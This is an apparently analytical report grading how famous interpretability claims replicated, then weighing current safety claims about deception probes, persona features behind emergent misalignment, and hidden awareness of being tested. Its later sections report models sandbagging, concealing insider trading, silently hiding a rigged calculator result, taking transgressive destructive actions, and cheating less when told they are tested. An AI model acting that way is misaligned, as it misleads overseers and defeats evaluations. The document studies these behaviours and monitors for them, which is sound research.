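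A random network is also only one kind of network that lacks the mechanism. A trained model might have learned which words tend to occur together without learning a grammatical rule, and a probe for the rule could succeed on such a model much more often than on a random network. If it succeeded 30% of the time, a positive result would raise the probability that a model had learned the rule to only 75%, even if the probe almost never succeeded on random networks.

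## How many of the claims held

Three of the 22 claims held in their original wording. Fourteen survived in a narrower form, four failed and one is unsettled.

| No. | Claim | Original evidence | Decisive check | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Representations encode part of speech beyond word identity | Probe | Comparison with context-free word vectors in eleven languages | Narrowed |
| 2 | Syntax trees can be read linearly from BERT | Probe | Sentences with made-up words | Narrowed |
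| 3 | A probe trained without labels finds what a model believes | Probe | A proof, and prompts with distracting words or opinions | Failed |
| 4 | BERT's layers follow the order surface, syntax, semantics | Probe | Reanalysis of the published scores | Narrowed |
| 5 | Attention weights explain individual predictions | Attention weights | Removing heavily weighted items; models trained to mislead | Failed |
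| 6 | Certain heads correspond to particular grammatical relations | Attention weights | Random-weight baseline | Held |
| 7 | Most heads can be removed with little loss | Intervention | Removing many heads together | Narrowed |
| 8 | Attention to separators is a null operation | Attention weights | Tracing and removing attention sinks in other models | Narrowed |
| 9 | Language models handle agreement across intervening nouns | Behaviour | Nonsense sentences and a wider range of verbs | Narrowed |
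| 10 | BERT ignores negation | Behaviour | Larger test sets | Narrowed |
| 11 | Facts can be read out by filling blanks | Behaviour | Prompts that favour an answer whatever the subject | Narrowed |
| 12 | Pretraining depends little on word order | Behaviour | Tests for order information in the shuffled models | Narrowed |
| 13 | Fine-tuned BERT relies on word overlap | Behaviour | 100 fine-tuning runs | Narrowed |
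| 14 | Top-activating examples show what a neuron represents | Activating examples | Random directions and other collections of text | Failed |
| 15 | Individual neurons store individual facts | Intervention | The same search applied to grammar | Narrowed |
| 16 | Most neurons mix unrelated concepts because of superposition | Activating examples | Audits of neurons in newer models | Unsettled |
| 17 | Models use the information that probes recover | Probe | Tasks that don't need the property; erasure | Failed |
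| 18 | BERT relies on a linear encoding of number for agreement | Intervention | Reversing the number, in 25 copies of BERT | Held |
| 19 | GPT models store facts in the middle feed-forward layers | Intervention | Comparing tracing with the success of edits | Narrowed |
| 20 | Induction heads exist and copy | Intervention | Removing the heads from later models | Held |
| 21 | Induction heads account for most in-context learning | Intervention | Comparison with function-vector heads | Narrowed |
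| 22 | The indirect-object circuit is faithful and complete | Intervention | Other kinds of ablation; a search for the worst case | Narrowed |

Claim 17 counts as failed because it is about probing in general. A reader who gives more weight to BERT's use of part of speech could count it as narrowed.

### Which claims did best

| Original evidence | Claims | Held | Narrowed | Failed | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
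| Probes | 1–4, 17 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention weights | 5, 6, 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Behaviour | 9–13 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Activating examples | 14, 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventions | 7, 15, 18–22 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

None of the seven claims that began with an intervention failed. This is expected, since an intervention tests whether the model uses what the researcher found, but it is weak evidence that such claims are more reliable. If the four failures had been spread at random among the 21 settled claims, the chance that none of these seven would have failed is still one in six. Some of the labels are also rough, since claim 21 rested on interventions only in small models.

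Later work narrowed all five behavioural claims. A behavioural test measures the claimed behaviour directly, so the result rarely disappears, but testing new sentences or another training run nearly always shows a limit to the claim.

The claims also differ in how much they assert:

| Statement | Claims | Held | Narrowed | Failed | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is recoverable or exists | 1, 2, 6, 9, 11, 20 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
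| A component has a given function | 3, 8, 14, 15, 18, 19 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A mechanism or pattern accounts for most of a behaviour, or holds in general | 4, 5, 7, 10, 12, 13, 16, 17, 21, 22 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Modest claims held more often, as the grading rules made likely, but there are too few claims to tell how big the difference is. The 90% interval for the share that held, calculated by the method explained below, is 13% to 66% for the first row and 1% to 26% for the last.

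Bold wording is common in this field, and not only in abstracts, where space is short. In the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, 53.3% of claims in abstracts and 52.9% of claims elsewhere had wording that could be read as stronger than the method allowed. The average rate was highest in papers that search for circuits (64%) and lowest in applied papers (35%). But a boldly worded finding can still be sound. One of the papers the team used to calibrate its ratings described its result as fully reverse-engineering an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated that result.

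### The shares and their uncertainty

Excluding the unsettled claim leaves 21 claims. Of these, 3 (14%) held if narrowed claims count as failures, and 17 (81%) held if they count as successes.

To see how uncertain these shares are, suppose that each claim of this kind has the same unknown chance p of holding, and that before looking at any claims we treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k successes in n claims, the probability of each value of p is proportional to

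pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is the Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. Its average is

estimate = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

and cutting 5% off each end leaves a 90% interval.

| Rule | Successes | Distribution | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 of 21 | Beta(4, 19) | 4/23 = 17% | 6% to 32% |
| Lenient | 17 of 21 | Beta(18, 5) | 18/23 = 78% | 63% to 91% |

Counting the unsettled claim as a success rather than a failure would raise the strict estimate only from 17% to 21%, and the lenient one from 75% to 79%.

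The two intervals don't overlap, so the definition of success affects the estimate more than the small number of claims does. Most of the early findings survived in some form, but few survived as stated. As prior odds for Bayes' rule, the strict estimate gives about 1 to 5 that a famous claim will stand as worded, and the lenient estimate gives about 3.6 to 1 that at least part of it will.

The calculation treats the claims as independent, but they are not. Claims 20 and 21 come from the same paper, claims 15 and 19 both concern facts in feed-forward networks, and a flaw in one method can invalidate several claims at once. If the 21 claims were only as informative as seven independent ones, the same strict share, 1 of 7, would have an interval of 5% to 47%.

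### Fame and missing replications

The intervals also assume a random sample, but these claims are on the list because they are famous. They reflect what researchers chose to study, which was mostly BERT and English in the review of 337 articles on syntax. The intervals therefore can't be used to estimate how well findings from lesser-known papers, or about other models and languages, would have held up.

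Fame probably lowers the strict share, because famous claims attract more checks and every check is another chance to find an exception. If each check has a 20% chance of finding one, a claim that faces one check has an 80% chance of standing, but a claim that faces five has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Some of the narrowing in the table may therefore reflect how often the claims were checked. A claim that nobody has tested would show no narrowing, but it would deserve less confidence.

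Other effects work in the opposite direction. A claim that collapsed within months may never have become famous, so the list could be missing some of the worst failures. People who fail to replicate a result may also not publish, because they suspect their own code or because a failure is harder to get past reviewers. But successful replications also go unpublished, because they make dull papers. I don't think anyone can say which effect is larger.

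### If another reader graded the claims

Another reader would disagree with some of the grades. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give an idea of how many. They had two people independently rate 30 interpretability papers from their titles and abstracts, using the same written rules. Raw agreement overstates how well such raters agree, because two people who guessed would sometimes match, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

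κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The statistic κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The raters agreed 80% of the time on whether a paper made a causal claim (κ = 0.56). They agreed 57% of the time on whether it disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26), mainly because they differed over whether an informal remark about limitations counted. Choosing between "held" and "narrowed" requires a similar judgment about how much a later qualification matters.

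At those rates of agreement, a second reader would change between four and nine of the 22 grades. The comparison is loose, because Lin and Liu's raters were judging something else and had only the abstracts. Still, three changed grades is a mild test. This is what happens if all three go the same way:

| Rule | Change | Successes | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Claims 2, 7 and 13 move up to held | 6 of 21 | 30% | 16% to 47% |
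| Strict | Claims 6, 18 and 20 move down to narrowed | 0 of 21 | 4% | 0% to 13% |
| Lenient | Claims 5, 14 and 17 move up to narrowed | 20 of 21 | 91% | 80% to 98% |
| Lenient | Claims 12, 21 and 22 move down to failed | 14 of 21 | 65% | 48% to 80% |

A reader might say that claim 13 simply held, because all 100 fine-tuned BERTs showed the tendency, or that claim 22 failed, because the circuit is not complete. Claim 18 is the least secure of the three that held, because the check that confirmed it was another intervention. That intervention did, however, predict a specific error.

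Plausible regrading of three claims therefore puts the strict estimate anywhere from 4% to 30% and the lenient one from 65% to 91%. Throughout these ranges, a famous claim is unlikely to have stood as written under the strict rule, though most claims kept some truth under the lenient one.

### Replication in psychology and the social sciences

The best-known comparison comes from psychology. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies, using the original materials where it could. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the replicated effects were on average half as large. The replication's 95% confidence interval included the original effect in 47% of cases. When the team pooled the original and new data, 68% of the effects were significant,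 assuming the original results were unbiased.

A larger project had somewhat better results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims (151), or 49% when counted by paper. Across thirteen definitions of success, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, so interpretability is not the only field where strict and lenient rules give different results. In cancer biology, fewer than half of the results from 50 experiments held up when replicated, The New York Times (2026) reports.

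One original study and one replication may not be enough to establish whether a finding replicated, under any definition of success. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) simulated studies of the sizes typical in that project and found that none of the usual methods was reliable for judging whether a replication had succeeded. Several of the 22 grades also depend heavily on a single later paper.

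The 14% measures something different from psychology's 36% and 55%, so comparing them doesn't show that interpretability is less reliable. The replication projects tested whether repeating an experiment with new participants would produce the same effect. In most of the 22 cases, nobody disputed the original measurements. Claim 3, for example, failed because of what the probe's accuracy turned out to mean. An equivalent of the strict grade in psychology would require both that the effect replicated and that the theory behind it passed a different kind of test. The replication rates don't measure how often that happens.

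### Rerunning code in language research

NLP researchers have mostly counted something even narrower, whether results can be reproduced. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a distinction by Cohen and others between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. For example, a team might report that its parser scores 91.2% (a value), that this beats an older parser (a finding), and that attention is good for parsing (a conclusion). A rerun that scores 90.8% doesn't reproduce the value, but the finding and the conclusion may still hold.

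*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) covers 549 scores that someone had tried to reproduce under the same conditions as the original. In 36 cases the attempt produced no score, for instance because the code didn't work. Of the other 513, 77 matched exactly, or 15% (the paper prints 14.03%, which is 77 out of 549). About three-fifths of the differences were larger than 1%, and about a quarter were larger than 5%. When the scores differed, the new one was worse 59% of the time. Belz and colleagues could not explain this, given that the reruns were supposed to be identical.

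They also cite a more relevant survey, in which researchers said that 24.9% of their attempts to reproduce their own results, and 56.7% of their attempts to reproduce another team's, had failed to reach the same conclusions. These figures are self-reported, and researchers who had recently failed to replicate a result may have been more likely to respond.

Two cases in the review show that conclusions can differ even when the numbers are similar. In one, a team rebuilt six systems that had competed at judging arguments. One score matched exactly, the other five came within 0.036, and the ranking was identical. But the test data had contained accidental clues to the answers, and the systems did much worse on a corrected version, so the closely replicated results were still poor evidence that the systems could judge arguments. In the other, four teams tried to reproduce the same paper on essay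 scoring and found similarly large deviations, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed.

### An audit of interpretability code

The most direct comparison is *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 30 interpretability research outputs. The researchers built an AI evaluator that reads a project's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist. It found at least one reproducibility failure in 93% of the outputs and at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion without enough support, in 80%. Only 10% failed a check of whether the findings or method carried over to a new model, new data or a similar task.

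AI agents produced 20 of the 30 outputs. Ten of these were attempts to replicate known results, including induction heads and the indirect-object circuit, and ten were answers to open questions. In the attempt on the circuit, the agent's version retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name, but the agent still reported strong support for the hypothesis. The agent's failure has no bearing on claim 22.

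The other ten were published projects by human researchers, including the causal tracing and ROME code behind claim 19. Bai and colleagues give the headline rates for all 30 together, but the human figures can be worked out from their other results. All 20 agent outputs failed the item on statistical significance, one of the coherence checks, so the human projects account for the other four of the 24 coherence failures. All the failures to generalise were in human projects.

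| Check | All 30 outputs | The 20 by AI agents | The 10 by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one coherence failure | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| At least one reproducibility failure | 28 | 18 to 20 | 8 to 10 |
| At least one failure to generalise | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The human projects were much more coherent than the agents' work, but not clearly more reproducible. Coherence failures appeared in 40% of the human projects, compared with 100% for the agents. On average, the human projects passed 78.9% of all checklist items, compared with about 75% for the agents. Defects in the human projects included missing code for two reported experiments in one and a corrupted notebook file in another.

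The 93% failure rate reflects a strict standard. The evaluator checked each project three times, and one bad mark on one item in one run counted as a failure. The items include whether every block of code runs without an error and whether any block repeats another. The evaluator and the human experts agreed on the repetition item only 30% to 40% of the time. The results themselves held up better. The rerun numbers were more than 5% off in 11 of the 30 outputs, and the rerun led to a different conclusion in only one.

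The same 30 outputs have a failure rate of 93%, 37% or 3%, depending on whether one counts any defect, a changed number or a changed conclusion. Psychology shows a similar but smaller spread. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on teams that reran the analyses of 64 recent articles. Of these articles, 58.2% were fully reproducible from the authors' final data, but only 28.4% were fully reproducible from the raw data.

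Even the 3% figure doesn't measure how many of the conclusions are true, because a rerun repeats any flaw in the original design. All four claims that failed in the first table could have passed an audit like this one.

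## What the record implies for current safety claims

By the estimates in the previous section, a famous early claim had about a one-in-six chance of holding up as worded and about a four-in-five chance of surviving in some form. Those odds are a reasonable starting point for a new claim, before anyone looks at its evidence. The claims below, from 2025 and 2026, concern whether a model is deceiving people, whether training has made it malicious, and whether it suspects it is being tested.

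### Probes for deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others, 2025) claims that linear probes can detect when a model is trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that is merely wrong doesn't count as strategically deceptive.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe is trained. The model is told to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, then reads a simple statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as if it were its own answer. The probe learns to tell from the model's representations which instruction the model received. It is never given the last five tokens of the answer, so it can't just detect whether the statement is true.

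The original probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) on a safety evaluation. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen deceptive response as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets, where its average score was 0.689. It did best (0.984) when the prompt told the model to lie, and scored only 0.518 on sandbagging. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, it scored 0.374, which means it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. They also cite earlier tests in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play.

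They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. A probe that had found one general representation of deception should not depend so much on wording. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised the average score to 0.797, but that choice used the test results. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Honest and deceptive responses within a dataset are therefore easy to separate, but the probes may be picking up on differences other than deception.

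In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked at why the probes transfer badly. They trained one on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then searched the 100 directions along which the training representations varied most, using labelled test examples to pick the ones that transferred best. With about 15 directions, the two weaker scores rose to about 0.93 and 0.83. Ordinary training had therefore missed a better probe available in the same training data. The directions the ordinary probe relied on most appeared to reflect surface features of the role-play examples, though Yoo and Skapars did not check this by altering the model.

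Even a perfect score on new topics can mislead. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography, science or history scored 1.000 on each of the other subjects, but warns that the probe may have detected the template used to produce the lies.

All these scores also assume that someone labelled the test responses correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned to respond that way to the name, without any idea of what Alice believes.

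Role-play makes labelling even harder. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. MASK would score the reply as dishonest, but writing fiction isn't an attempt to deceive the reader. Prompts can also change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case it was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen".

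Labels could instead come from the reasoning that models write out before answering, which sometimes includes a plan to deceive. But then every example labelled deceptive would contain text about deceiving someone. A probe could learn to detect that text, and might then miss a model that deceives without writing about it.

The closest earlier case is the truth probe trained without labels, which found whatever difference was most prominent in its data. Labels reduce that problem, but role-played lies still differ from honest answers in many ways. Unlike most claims in this report, a claim about a monitor can hold even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. The probe only has to give correct warnings where people deploy it, so transfer matters more than a causal test. One can reasonably be confident that a probe can recognise deception that closely resembles its training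 data. Two outside tests have already narrowed the general claim in the title, although both used smaller models than the original did.

### Persona features

In 2025, Jan Betley and others found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and reported a "toxic persona" feature that "most strongly controls emergent misalignment".

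They found it with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and measured how much each feature's average activation rose on 44 test prompts.
2. They took the 1,000 features that rose most and added each one to the original model's activations, a technique called steering.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

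The strongest of the ten features responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o's answers malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The team suggests that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplified the imitation.

The feature might also give early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but the misalignment tests first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The team acknowledges that this was an easy case, because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short training run.

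Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on GPT-4o without its weights, but they can try the method on other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In each model, they took the 200 features that fine-tuning had increased most and chose about 30 whose descriptions looked promising. A fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment when added. In three of the models, they also tried 50 random features from the same 200. The highest misalignment rate for each feature averaged 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features and 0.06% to 0.20% for the random ones.

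Two of their results count against a simple reading of the OpenAI paper. The size of a feature's increase during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment the feature caused, so a large increase is weak evidence that a feature is responsible. In two of the models, subtracting the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove the misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised misalignment to 62%, while fine-tuning that model raised it to 35% at most. A feature can therefore be strong enough to cause misalignment even when fine-tuning causes it in some other way.

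Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested that route more directly, without a sparse autoencoder. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and derived a small set of persona directions from the differences between the model's representations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

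Removing the persona directions stopped misalignment from spreading, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on. A model that never learns to give bad medical advice has nothing to generalise from. The experiment can't separate these two effects, which weakens it as evidence that fine-tuning needs the persona directions to spread misalignment.

Other parts of the explanation are less certain. Vetter and colleagues retrieved the web documents that most activated the harmful features, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from them did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a second process alongside the shift towards bad characters.

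The earlier claim most similar to the persona claim is number 18, in which researchers reversed a direction in BERT and produced the predicted verb errors. The modest version of the persona claim, that some directions can raise and lower emergent misalignment, deserves high confidence because it is now supported by interventions, random controls and outside tests in five open models. The claim that these features "control" emergent misalignment, if it means that fine-tuning works mainly through them, is more likely to be narrowed, as claim 15 about knowledge neurons was.

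### What laboratories concluded about sparse autoencoders

The OpenAI team called its result a "positive update" on the usefulness of methods like sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user prompt. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, and the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

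In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar result. The autoencoders initially seemed good at exposing misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods could achieve much the same. The researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to outperform simpler methods, recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results" and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

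In late 2025, the DeepMind team announced a wider shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems with measurable results. The team advised researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported this advice with Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods. Anthropic still works on sparse autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include a new variety.

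These negative results only slightly weaken the persona findings. The OpenAI team used its autoencoder to suggest candidates and then tested them by steering, so a poor suggestion would waste time but not produce a false result. The negative results do more to weaken claims that use a feature's description as evidence, because most of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered few of the known features.

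### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety evaluations would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested. Some models write down such suspicions, but others might have them without mentioning them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) claims that Anthropic's new method "can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness".

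A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One receives a representation h and writes a short text z about it. The other reads only the text and tries to reconstruct the representation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the team measures as

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the representations)

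The trained autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. If the text contains no useful information about h, the second model can't do better than guess the average, which scores zero.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. It decides not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning in the example doesn't mention a test. But one text from the autoencoder includes "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

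To measure this systematically, the team took texts for 50 random tokens from each response. If a grader model judged that any of those texts referred to a test, the response counted as aware. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, no response mentioned a test openly.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the team checked whether the measure moved as expected:

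| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Real coding sessions instead of evaluations | 2 of 50 flagged, both about designing evaluations |
| Steering towards or away from test awareness, in six evaluations | Rose or fell as predicted in all six |
| Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic, in eleven evaluations | Equal or lower in all eleven, though several differences were within noise |

Counting a response as aware if even one of its 50 texts is flagged makes the measure sensitive to small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one text in a thousand at random, it would flag about 5% of responses. The coding sessions suggest that the real error rate is not much higher, but they differ from exam questions in subject and style.

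A bigger problem is that the grader counts recognising a benchmark's format as awareness of being tested. Its positive examples include the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known coding benchmark. A model can represent that a problem looks like a benchmark question without representing that someone is testing it now, just as a person can recognise an old exam question in a textbook. The realism edits can't separate these possibilities, because they make a prompt look less like a benchmark and less like a test.

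The texts also contain many false statements about what the model has read, and longer training did not reduce them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes, especially those that recur over several tokens, more than details. The first stage of training may also have introduced errors because it used summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus wrote them in response to a prompt about what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at a given point in a text, which the team says introduces unknown biases. The method also misses real awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the number that openly mentioned a test.

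The paper corroborates several of its findings with other methods, but each check supports only the finding it tested. In one case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's texts suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and attribution graphs, which trace the features that influence an output, supported this. In another case, the texts led the team to faulty training data that explained why Claude sometimes replied in Russian. Neither result confirms the measurements of test awareness.

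The best causal evidence also concerns something else. Claude was asked for an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text, converted the original and edited text back into representations, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. So the text had captured something that influenced the answer, but the team reports that the experiment does not seem to replicate on the public version of Claude.

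This claim shares features with three claims that failed: a readout with no ground truth (claim 3), an explanation that is easy to find plausible (claim 5), and information that a model may hold without using (claim 17). It has better support than any of them had at first, because the measure moved as predicted under three kinds of change. A rise or fall between two similar tests is therefore decent evidence, but the percentages themselves are not, and the team warns against reading them as the model's degree of belief.

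### The newest system cards

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report it published with the model, states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". On a modest reading, this means that Mythos 5 represents an action as forbidden while carrying it out. Showing that the model weighs this and goes ahead anyway would take more evidence. In the calculator example, texts about deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers took them as a sign that it had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

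The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, makes a stronger kind of claim. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behavioural audit, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more requires the awareness to be connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

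This is a claim that the model uses its suspicion, and in the earlier record it took an intervention to establish that kind of claim. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of test awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit's good results.

An outside behavioural test gives a first indication for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released with Mythos 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that invites cheating. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The test covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested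 also differs from the model coming to suspect it by itself. Still, the 43% lacks this kind of measurement, which needs no access to the model's internals.

### Does the old rate carry over?

The three claims with published experiments have passed very different checks:

| Check | Deception probe | Persona features | Unspoken test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control baseline | Weak: similar probes flag fiction and role-play | Passed, against random features and directions | Partly passed, against ordinary use |
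| Causal test | None in the retests | Passed by adding and subtracting features | Steering moved the measure; effect on behaviour not established |
| Second method | None in the retests | Passed, without an autoencoder | Partly passed, with rewritten prompts |
| Other models | Much weaker in two smaller models | Similar results in five open models | Opus 4.6 only |
| Outside replication | Narrowed the claim | Supported it, but not in GPT-4o | None on Opus 4.6, whose weights are closed |

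There are good reasons to expect current claims to hold up better than the early ones. Researchers now routinely steer or ablate what they find, whereas most early probing papers reported only a high score, and no early claim that began with an intervention failed outright. Papers also combine methods more often, which helps most when the methods can fail for different reasons, as when a text about Russian speakers led researchers to faulty training data. Two readings of the same activations, graded by similar language models, are much less independent.

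The reasons for pessimism are more specific to safety. Most of the checks that exposed problems in BERT and GPT-2 needed the model's weights. Outsiders don't have the weights for Claude or GPT-4o, so they can only try the method on another model, and a failure there might just mean that the models differ. Each closed model also usually comes from a single training run, so outsiders can't test whether a finding holds across runs, as they could with the 25 MultiBERTs. Safety claims are also harder to check against ground truth. Linguists largely agree on the subject of a sentence, but there is no agreed set of responses in which a model is strategically deceptive.

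Current evidence for persona features is already better than the old one-in-six chance of a claim standing as worded would alone suggest. That chance seems too high for statements about what a closed model "knows" or "is aware of" when they are based on readouts that only its developer can check. Such statements may still be a useful reason to investigate a model further, but they are poor evidence that the model is safe.

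### Proposals for auditing and replication

Peer review has not prevented contradictions between papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Readers had no good way to choose between them until a third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

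Lan and colleagues propose continuous review after publication. Researchers would attach replications, failed replications, criticism and small follow-up results to a paper on a shared platform, where anyone could respond. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across forums, social media and private messages. Practices that proved useful would become guidelines, which the community could revise. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If a later result discredited a way of reading activations, for instance, people could look up every safety claim that relied on it.

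The proposal is a position paper, so there is no evidence yet that such a system would work. The paper warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The disagreements between Lin and Liu's two raters suggest that consistent judgments would also be hard to get.

Some organised replication has begun. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies in one place. Such a group can rerun the persona experiments on open models and test natural language autoencoders on those for which Anthropic has released trained versions and code. It can't check the 43% reported for Mythos 5.2 unless Anthropic shares the model's activations and the audit transcripts.
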